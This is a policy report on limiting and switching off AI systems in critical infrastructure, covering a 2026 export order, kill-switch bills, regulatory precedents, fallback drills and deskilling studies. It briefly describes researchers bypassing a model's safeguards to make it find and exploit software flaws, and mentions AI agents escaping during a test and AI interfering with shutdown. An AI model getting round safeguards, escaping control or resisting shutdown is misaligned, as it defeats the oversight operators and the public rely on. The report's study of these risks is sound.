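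Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds cited in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against diverting goods to military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about diversion. But it finds no precedent for using that regulation to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country.

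The central legal dispute is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call a chatbot's answer a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The department could reply that rivals can train their own models on the answers, so access gives away part of the technology. But the regulations exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that in three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014, the department treated remote access to software as outside export control.

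Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written for Lawfare three days after the order, is more sympathetic to the government. He found the legal framework plausible on its face and suggested that a model's dangerous answers might count as controlled technology. But he called the letter "standardless" and concluded that Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is to switch frontier models on and off.

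An export power is a poor tool for protecting a service from the AI it uses, whatever its legal merits, because it does not cover an American engineer using a model in an American control room. American users lost access in June only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else.

#### The evidence

The letter did not explain the security concern, and the government has published no technical evidence for it. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said this made a cyber weapon operable. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks also said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

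Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the same finding as a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor flaws. The company later reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep the exploit from attackers, who could have used a weaker model. But this evidence comes from the company subject to the order, so outsiders had to weigh Anthropic's own tests against the government's assertions.

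At a congressional hearing in July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said the law did not require it (S&P Global, 2026). The Energy Department would have been an obvious agency to ask about the effects on the grid. It reviews ordinary export licence applications, but this letter did not need its formal approval.

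#### How users coped

Anthropic's other models kept working, and the error message that Willison received suggested Opus 4.8, an adequate substitute for many office tasks. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that some businesses had built the withdrawn models into their production work, which stopped mid-task. Their continuity plans covered a supplier's failure, but not a government order that the supplier had to obey and could not reverse. Most of these businesses had no contractual remedy.

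Security teams complained most. In their letter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), the executives objected that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Cyber Security News likewise reports that those who protect critical infrastructure lost their most advanced tools for finding vulnerabilities. These accounts do not report that the loss led to a power cut, unsafe operation or successful attack at an infrastructure operator. This is weak evidence that such withdrawals are harmless, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few operators could have come to depend on it.

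In a similar withdrawal, the transmission company's vendor would want to restore service quickly and might switch the assistant to another model overnight. The company's change plan requires all the original tests to be repeated for a switch to another developer's model. An order meant to reduce risk could therefore lead to an untested product in the control room unless the company refused the switch.

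#### How the order ended

The second letter, on 26 June, restored access to Mythos 5 for a group that Anthropic described as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and institutions. The government could have exempted these organisations on the first day, which would have spared defenders two weeks without the model.

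Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests and sends them to Opus 4.8 instead. The model therefore behaved differently when it became available again on 1 July, so an operator would have needed to repeat its own tests before resuming use.

Nobody outside the negotiations could tell what standard Anthropic had met. After the second letter, Wingrove and Metz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it was unclear what steps the company had to take. Other developers could not prepare for the same test, and customers could not estimate how long the next withdrawal might last. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates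 how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Based on the company's account of the June bypass, it would presumably score low on the first two.

### When a limit is worth its cost

Let *p* be the daily chance of a serious failure while the AI system is in use and *h* the daily chance on the fallback system. Let *L* be the loss from such a failure and *C* the daily cost of doing without the AI. A limit reduces the expected loss by (*p* − *h*)*L* per day, so it pays when

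(*p* − *h*)*L* > *C*.

Suppose that *p* is 0.002 (one serious failure in 500 days), *L* is $200 million and *C* is $100,000. All the numbers in this calculation are invented.

| Limit | Daily chance of failure under the limit | Expected loss avoided per day | Cost per day | Net gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full withdrawal, strong fallback | 0.0005 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Full withdrawal, weak fallback | 0.0018 | $40,000 | $100,000 | −$60,000 |
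| Switching advice off, alarm grouping on, strong fallback | 0.0006 | $280,000 | $20,000 | $260,000 |

The suspect system is equally dangerous in the first two rows, but withdrawing it makes sense only with the strong fallback. The break-even value of *h* is 0.0015. Above that, a regulator would do better to leave a suspect system running, and a legal power to switch it off would be unusable in practice. The third row shows that narrow limits are valuable because disabling only the dangerous function gives up a little safety but avoids most of the loss from withdrawing the whole system.

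The regulator can use the same formula to decide how much evidence of a fault it needs before acting. Suppose it does not know whether the product is faulty, and the daily chance of a serious failure is 0.01 if the product is faulty and 0.0002 if it is sound. With the strong fallback, a full withdrawal is justified once the regulator thinks a fault is more than about 8% likely. With the weak fallback, the threshold rises to about 21%. (A *p* of 0.002 corresponds to a probability of about 18%, between the two.) Demanding proof of a fault before any limit would therefore be a mistake when the fallback is good. The regulator can also use the threshold to decide when to lift the order. If investigators trace the bad advice to a local note and the probability of a fault in the product falls to 2%, continuing the limit does more harm than good.

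An operator making this calculation for itself may get a different answer. If the transmission company bears only $50 million of the $200 million loss and its neighbours and customers bear the rest, even the strong fallback saves the company just $75,000 per day, less than the $100,000 cost. The company would then keep using the assistant when society would be better off if it stopped. This difference between the company's interest and society's is the main economic argument for giving an outside authority the power to limit use.

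*h* is the hardest number to estimate because it changes with the circumstances. A fallback that is safe in normal conditions may be dangerous in a storm, and if 20 utilities lose the same product on the same day, they may all need the same few contractors. An order should therefore give each operator a short period to hand over safely, unless the AI system is causing the emergency.

### Other powers and proposals

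#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give shutdown orders a statutory basis. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to suspend particular users or shut down a model after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, and a loss of control. The bill would initially cover companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop.

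A company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million per day.

The bill leaves important gaps for infrastructure. It sets no maximum duration for an order and no test for lifting one. The Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing rules about shutdown capability, but the bill does not repeat this requirement for orders. The developer would have to notify affected users where practicable. Only the company under the order would have a right to petition, so a utility that lost its AI assistant would depend on the developer to argue its case.

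The trigger is also narrower than the bill's name suggests. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face breach in support of the bill. But the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes events during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. A court might decide that the exclusion stopped applying once they left the test environment. The invented overload would almost certainly not qualify, because it killed nobody, caused less than $100 million in damage and involved an assistant that was working on its assigned task. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) was still pressing for passage by the end of the year.

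#### Anthropic's leaked bill

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, would require much stronger evidence. The government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. This would prevent a repeat of the June order, in which an official acted alone on unpublished evidence. This standard also seems stricter than the one Amodei proposed in June, a power to block models that pose "unacceptable risks" based on outside assessment.

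A standard of imminent catastrophe may leave no time to act against a model that might help someone build a weapon, and it would rarely apply to a control-room assistant, since a regional blackout may not count as a catastrophe. Court approval can still be fast. American courts can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, on limited evidence and sometimes without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days. A limit on AI use could work the same way, with a low standard for the first order and a full hearing before any renewal.

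#### Powers in Europe and Britain

Under the EU's AI Act, a national authority with sufficient reason to suspect that an AI system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must first evaluate it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system. Other member states and the European Commission then have three months to object. The authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. For general-purpose models, the Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

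This procedure gives companies a fairer hearing than Anthropic had in June, but it is too slow for a fault that could recur in the next storm. Because the high-risk duties have been postponed, authorities also have few infrastructure rules to enforce against vendors yet.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister direct regulated organisations to respond to national security threats. Any directed action must be necessary and proportionate, according to UK Parliament documents. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would add "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency, according to ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*. Computer Weekly reports that data centres would get as much notice as possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court. They would have to take mitigation measures and introduce incident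 monitoring before resuming. The House bill has no such condition for restarting. But shutting down a whole data centre is a blunt measure if hospitals and utilities also run ordinary software there.

#### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

A government can also restrict a developer's products without finding fault in a model. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract talks broke down. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

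The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

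The majority's reasoning could apply far beyond Anthropic, because every developer that updates its models remotely can influence those models. Infrastructure operators can lose a product because of a political or contractual dispute unrelated to its performance. The designation also has no natural end, since no test of the model could settle the dispute.

### Aircraft, reactors and the grid

Older industries have used emergency limits for decades. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft. Less than three weeks later it approved an inspection procedure, and each aircraft could fly again after passing inspection. The FAA issues such orders when it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design. The same trigger would be sensible for AI products, because many control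 rooms can use the same faulty model.

Regulators can err by waiting as well as by acting. In 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people, regulators in China and Europe grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. It then stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months while Boeing changed the flight-control software.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make an order effective immediately when public safety requires it. The plant's owner can ask to have the immediate effect set aside on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". In 1987 the commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that control-room staff had slept on duty, and the plant did not restart until 1989. The order responded to inattention rather than broken equipment, so it is a precedent for limiting an AI system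 whose human supervisors have stopped checking it.

Electricity law has the clearest time limit. If the President declares a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary can order measures to protect the grid. Each order expires after 15 days unless the President confirms in writing that the need continues. The law covers cyberattacks, physical attacks and solar storms, so the Secretary could perhaps order utilities to disconnect an AI assistant that an attacker had compromised, but not one that was reading an outdated note.

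| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | What ends the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Commerce Department | None | Negotiation, with no published test |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | None | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | A risky system that breaks the rules | National authority | None fixed | Correction of the fault |
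| Aircraft grounding | Unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of the design | FAA | None fixed | Approved inspection or repair |
| Nuclear shutdown order | Danger to public health or safety | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None fixed | Conditions set by the commission |
| Grid security emergency | Attack or solar storm | Energy Secretary, after a presidential declaration | 15 days, renewable | Expiry, unless the President confirms the need |

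Even a firm expiry date can fail to limit use if renewal is easy. In May 2025 the Energy Department used a different emergency power to keep the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open for 90 days, and then renewed the order repeatedly. A cap on the number of renewals would prevent this, though a long emergency might then require new legislation.

The comparison with aviation has an important limit, because someone has to keep balancing an electricity grid while the AI system is off. A grounded aircraft is safe, and its passengers can take another flight. The FAA can therefore usually count on a very low *h* in the formula, while an electricity regulator first has to find out what *h* is.

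### Arguments against the power, and the replies

A government can use safety powers to punish a company it dislikes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order while the Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that if risk measures can serve as political leverage, people should judge them by their effect on democratic accountability as well as on technical grounds. Published criteria that apply equally to every developer would make abuse easier to detect. Courts can strike down an abusive order, but a small vendor might go bankrupt before winning its case.

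Abuse is also possible without a statute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* points out that the government is left to improvise with export controls and supply-chain powers. Those powers also pressure developers to follow the supposedly voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has tools to limit their models if they do not comply.

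Such pressure may also make developers less candid. One legal expert asked Bloomberg Government why a developer would cooperate with government testing if it thought the results were wrong and could lead to a withdrawal. Protecting early reports would help, as would letting a company propose a correction before the government issues an order, unless the danger is immediate.

Limits on models may fail to stop attackers. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls need physical chokepoints, which software lacks, and Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that such controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. This is a strong objection to using limits on models against hacking, especially when attackers can download a comparable model, but a much weaker one to limiting a service's own use of AI. A regulator can tell a utility to stop using an assistant, wherever its model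 comes from, and can inspect the control room to check.

Withdrawing a model can also leave defenders worse off than attackers. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that a blunt restriction could slow the repair of software flaws and push people towards less transparent workarounds. Exempting defenders from the start would address most of these concerns, provided the list of exempt organisations exists before the emergency. The list would need to include small water companies as well as the large technology firms that already have early access.

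Foreign operators have the least protection. The June exemptions went to American organisations, and France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. They recommend that dependent countries negotiate guarantees of access to frontier models. Such a guarantee would need an exception for a model that turned out to be dangerous, so a foreign utility would still need a way to run without the model.

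## Fallback systems and how they are tested

An operator can switch off an AI system safely only if something else can do its work. The fallback has to work both when the AI system is unavailable and when staff no longer trust it. The first case is easier because staff notice a blank screen at once, whereas they may follow bad advice for hours before they stop trusting the system.

### Four kinds of fallback

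| Fallback | At the hypothetical transmission company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Engineers read the raw alarm list and plan switching from live measurements | Staff may be too few or out of practice |
| Simpler automation | Fixed rules group alarms by substation, and a conventional program calculates the flow on each line | It handles only situations that its designers foresaw |
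| Second AI system | Another vendor's assistant takes over | It may share a model, cloud provider or document collection with the first |
| Reduced service | The company sends less power through the lines and postpones planned work | It costs money and, at the extreme, leaves customers without power |

Manual operation has worked after a real attack. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the companies still had trained staff and equipment that could be operated on site.

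Reducing the service gives staff more room for error. When an engineer opened the wrong line in the storm, the two remaining lines could carry only 1,100 of the 1,200 megawatts. The company can pay power stations beyond the bottleneck to generate 100 megawatts more, which cuts the flow to 1,100, so the same mistake would not cause an overload. If the replacement power costs $50 more per megawatt-hour, this costs the company $5,000 an hour.

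Operators can also arrange fallbacks in order of severity. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on combining generative AI with operations research, gives a sequence for power grids. The first step is conservative redispatch, which changes the output of power stations to keep power flows well within limits. The second is automated protection. The last resort is controlled load shedding, in which the operator disconnects some customers to save the rest of the grid.

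### The steps of a handover

| Step | What staff do | What a drill should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Recognise that the AI system is unavailable or wrong | Time from the planted fault to the decision to stop relying on the system |
| Disconnect | Cut off the system's access and output | Time to confirmed disconnection, and anything else that stops working |
| Take over | Establish the state of the network and start making decisions | Time to the first correct decision, and whether staff know which lines are in service |
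| Hold the service | Run it without the AI system | Errors, unfinished work and staff needed per hour |
| Restore | Check the repaired system and bring it back in stages | Whether the system passed its tests first, and whether its records are up to date |

Operators need both practised skill and knowledge of the current situation to take over from an AI system, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) treats the two separately. An engineer may know how to switch a line but not which lines are out today, because the AI assistant has been tracking them. A drill that opens with a briefing on the state of the network would not reveal this problem.

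North American grid companies already practise a similar fallback. NERC's standard EOP-008 requires them to have a backup for the functions of their main control centre and to be able to switch to it within two hours. Each year they must test the changeover and run on the backup for at least two continuous hours. The main and backup systems must not depend on each other. The annual test does not have to include an AI assistant giving bad advice, because the standard covers the loss of a control centre. Adding that scenario should take little extra work, since the staff are already taking part.

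Two hours would be too short, however, because Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days in June. No drill can last that long, so the company has to work out separately whether it has enough people to cover three weeks of shifts.

### A drill at the transmission company

In this invented drill, the company's training simulator replays a storm with 1,000 alarms an hour. One of the four lines is out for repair. Two engineers and a supervisor know they are in an exercise but not what will go wrong. At 2:00 p.m. the trainers replace the current layout note with an old one that shows all four lines in service.

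The live calculation blocks bad recommendations at 2:04 and 2:07. At 2:09 the supervisor decides to stop using the assistant. The engineers turn it off within a minute, but their alarm list freezes because the vendor had routed every alarm through the assistant's server. It takes them until 2:17 to find the setting that sends alarms straight to their screens.

The trainers then ask each engineer to mark the lines in service on a blank diagram. One engineer reads the live breaker positions and marks the lines correctly. The other copies the assistant's earlier summary, which wrongly shows four lines. The engineers notice the disagreement and settle it at 2:24, and the supervisor asks for the flow to be cut to 1,100 megawatts.

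For the next four hours the engineers work through the alarms by hand. Each clears about 350 an hour, so the backlog grows by 300 an hour. They then correct the layout note and turn the assistant back on after it passes a short set of replays. Nobody has entered the afternoon's switching in the ticket system, so the assistant resumes work with outdated records.

| Step | Pass mark | Result | Correction |
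|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 10 minutes | 9 minutes | None |
| Disconnect | 2 minutes, with nothing else affected | 8 minutes; alarm list froze | Give alarms a separate route to the screens |
| Take over | Both engineers identify the lines in service within 5 minutes | One was wrong; 7 minutes to agree | Hide the assistant's old summaries when it is off |
| Hold the service | At most 200 unread alarms | 1,200 after four hours | Install a rule-based alarm filter; put a third engineer on call |
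| Restore | All switching on record before the assistant returns | None on record | Add this to the restart checklist |

No customer lost power in the simulation, so a company that checked only for blackouts would have recorded a success. The alarm filter may be the most useful correction, because if fixed rules halved the number of alarms, two engineers could keep up without a third.

The company should repeat the drill with other shifts, since one team's results may not be typical. It could also turn the assistant off for one ordinary shift a month. This would be a poor test of how staff would manage in a storm, but it would give them practice and might have exposed the frozen alarm list earlier.

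### What the joint guidance advises

CISA and its partners want failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They also advise operators to expand their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the ways an AI system can fail and the steps for bypassing or replacing it. Operators should define a known good state so that staff can tell when to restore a system from a backup.

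The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. They recommend training that includes checking the system's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or a worker's own senses. They favour human involvement in decisions partly because it keeps people in practice.

This advice is sensible, but the agencies set no interval between tests, no time limit for a handover and no minimum period for which the fallback must keep working. An operator could write a manual procedure, file it with the incident plan and never test it.

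### Evidence that people lose skills

Research from before generative AI gives good reason to expect some loss of skill. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, people lose skills they do not use, and lose cognitive and accuracy-based skills faster than physical ones. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which people step in less often as automation becomes more robust, and so become less able to step in when they have to.

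In 2014 Casner and colleagues published a study of 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Staff taking over from an AI control-room assistant would also be doing mostly mental tasks.

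The best-known measurement involving AI comes from hospitals, in a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

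*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of this kind. It notes that the procedures were not randomly assigned, so a change in patient mix, the season or a longer trend could explain the drop. The study also covered only one country and a short period.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, and measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could be due to chance.

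Among the seven inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this is misleading because three doctors with low rates did few procedures in the last phase. After allowing for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change.

The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not refute the Polish one. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the Polish drop. The typical doctor also used the AI for only about 100 procedures, while a control-room engineer might use an assistant every day for years.

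There seems to be no comparable before-and-after study of electricity control rooms, partly because few of them use AI advice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first such tools in a transmission control room. It offers staff several plans for relieving overloaded lines, which they previously devised themselves. Staff still make every decision, but the aviation evidence suggests that the ability to devise plans is the one most likely to fade. A company that introduces such a tool could measure the effect cheaply by testing its staff without the tool beforehand and once a year afterwards.

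Some regulators already require recent practice. To keep a licence active, a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Economists have started to treat fallback skill as an investment. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* discusses a model in which a firm gives up some output today to keep its workers engaged, because that builds the skill it will need when the AI fails.

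### How often to test a standby

Equipment and procedures can also fail without anyone noticing. For example, a password on the backup server may expire, or a written procedure may refer to a breaker that the company has since replaced. Suppose such hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per year, and the company tests the fallback every τ years and immediately repairs whatever it finds.

The chance of a failure between two tests is about λτ, as long as that number is small. The failure is equally likely to occur at any point in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. The fallback is therefore unavailable for a fraction of the time equal to about

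λτ/2.

If a fallback system has one hidden failure every ten years (λ = 0.1), testing it yearly leaves it unavailable 5% of the time. Testing it monthly reduces this to 0.4%.

Testing more often can make the fallback less available, because it may be unusable during each test. If each test takes the fallback out of service for *d* years, the fraction of time lost to testing is *d*/τ. The table assumes four hours per test.

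| Interval between tests | Hidden failures | Testing | Total time unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5.0% | 0.05% | 5.0% |
| Three months | 1.3% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| One month | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| One week | 0.1% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

The total is lowest when τ = √(2*d*/λ), which is about five weeks here. If staff can test the fallback without making it unavailable, the values in the middle column fall to zero and only cost and staff time limit testing.

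The formula also assumes that each test finds every failure. Suppose a monthly check confirms that the backup software starts, but a quarter of hidden failures involve staff or procedures and show up only in a full yearly drill. The fallback is then unavailable about 1.6% of the time, four times the figure calculated for monthly testing. Most of this downtime comes from failures the monthly check misses, so the company would gain more from a second full drill each year than from weekly software checks.

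One company can hardly estimate λ by itself. If 20 utilities each run one full test a year and find two hidden failures in total, λ is very roughly 0.1. This is another reason for utilities to share the results of their drills.

### Failures that reach the backup too

A standby that passes every test can still fail at the same moment as the system it replaces. Suppose each of two systems fails with probability *p* = 0.01 when needed. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability *p*², or 0.0001. Now suppose that a share β of each system's failures has a cause that disables both. The probability that both fail is then about

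β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.00008, so the probability that both systems fail is about 0.0011. Sharing a tenth of their failures makes a joint failure about 11 times as likely as it would be if they failed independently. Adding a third system with the same shared cause hardly helps, because the first term stays at 0.001. At β = 0.5 the probability is about 0.005, so the second system only halves the risk of having no working system.

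The value of β depends on what the two systems have in common. The table compares three backups for the control-room assistant.

| What goes wrong | Backup on the same model, in another cloud | Backup on another developer's model, in the same cloud | Fixed rules and live measurements on the company's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model update | Fails too | Works | Works |
| Government withdraws the model | Fails too | Works | Works |
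| Cloud outage | Works | Fails too | Works |
| Outdated layout note | Fails too | Fails too | Works |
| Faulty live measurements | May fail | May fail | Fails too |

The backup with fixed rules is the least capable, but it shares the fewest causes of failure with the assistant. It can also fail if its measurements are wrong, so engineers need a way to check them, such as telephoning someone at the substation.

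Products from two vendors can share a dependency that neither vendor mentions, and both can fail because of it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A spare Windows computer with the same security software was useless as a backup. For AI systems, the shared dependency could be a login service, a document collection or a small model that both vendors use to search that collection. The operator should ask both vendors for a full list of such dependencies, including those of their suppliers' suppliers. These dependencies are a practical example of the concentration that is a concern in the Carnegie paper.

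If a vendor does not know or refuses to answer, the company can still block its connection to the main vendor's cloud during a drill and see whether the backup keeps working. This would find many shared services, but it would not reveal a flaw shared by the two models.

### Montana's abandoned testing requirement

Montana nearly required tested fallbacks by law. The original text of Senate Bill 212, which Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced in January 2025, applied to critical infrastructure facilities that AI controls wholly or partly. It would have required companies to be able to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", and to consider the disruption that a full shutdown might cause.

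LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) shows that a Senate committee held a hearing on 30 January and passed an amended version on 25 February. Zolnikov himself requested the amendment, which removed these duties. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that the governor signed the bill on 16 April.

| | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
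| AI systems covered | Any machine-learning system that controls a facility wholly or partly | Only "critical" AI, with many exemptions |
| Return to human control | Within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Fallback | A fallback mechanism and a plan for operating without the AI system | No requirement |
| Review and testing | Annual | No requirement |
| Risk management policy | Must cover the fallback | Must be "reasonable" and consider a recognised framework |
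| Timing of the policy | No separate date | After deployment, with no deadline |

Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), now in force, also lets a company meet the policy requirement with a plan prepared under federal requirements. Under this law, a power station could start using a critical AI system before writing a policy and never try to run without the system. Some policies may still include a fallback, because the NIST framework mentioned in the law calls for ways to disengage or deactivate an AI system that doesn't work as intended, but companies only have to consider the framework.

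The amendment also changed the list of compelling interests that could justify the state in restricting computing. The original bill included the ability to shut down an AI system and return a facility to human control. The enacted text replaces this with the development of a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a state agency could still defend a rule that required tested fallbacks, but it would no longer have its clearest argument.

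The amendment gives no reason for the change. Zolnikov's public arguments were about regulating AI in general. "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way," he said, according to Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*. MultiState quotes him as saying that most states were going in the wrong direction "because of fear-mongering" and that this was unfair to business.

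The committee had a reasonable case for narrowing the bill, because as introduced it could have covered a small model that balances load on one controller as well as a system that runs a whole plant. But when the committee limited the duty to critical AI, it could have kept the test.

Public descriptions of the law did not always reflect the change. In a press release from the state's Senate Republicans, *Groundbreaking 'Right to Compute' legislation signed into law*, Schmauch wrote that facilities must make annual contingency plans for losing control of AI systems. The enacted text does not require an annual plan or a plan for losing control.

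Proposals elsewhere also do not require a tested fallback. The version of the *Ohio Right to Compute Act* that a House committee reported is somewhat stricter than Montana's law. Its required risk management policy would be due before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards, and would have to conform to a recognised framework. A model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts legislation for states to use, places no duty on operators. It mentions risk management policies only as a compelling interest that could justify a restriction.

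### How financial rules handle the same problem

Banks in Europe face much more specific duties. The UK's operational resilience rules require financial firms to identify their important services, such as payments, and set an impact tolerance for each. This is the most disruption a service can suffer without causing intolerable harm to customers or threatening the financial system. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. They must also map the people, technology and suppliers that each service depends on.

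Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, most of the firms covered must test their continuity plans at least once a year, and again after substantial changes to systems that support critical functions. They need exit strategies for technology suppliers that support those functions. Before signing a contract, they must consider whether it would leave them too dependent on a supplier they could not easily replace.

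Both sets of rules also cover suppliers. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 critical technology providers for direct oversight, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In Britain, the Treasury can designate critical third parties, which must meet resilience rules and test how they would cope with severe disruption.

The transmission company could borrow the idea of an impact tolerance. It might decide that an AI failure must never leave more than 50,000 customers without power for over two hours, and design its drills to test whether it can stay within that limit. Its exit plan would cover who owns the assistant's records, how the company can retrieve them, and how long a replacement would take to pass the original tests. Asking about these details is more useful than asking whether the company has a policy, because a drill can show that the answers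 are wrong.

The comparison with banks has limits. Electricity companies need shorter tolerances for outages because they cannot deliver power late, whereas a bank can often process a payment the next day. An exit plan that looks sound for one company can also fail if 20 utilities leave the same vendor at once, and only someone who sees all 20 plans could notice this. DORA is less than two years old, so it is too early to tell whether it has made serious outages rarer.

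### What fallbacks cost small utilities

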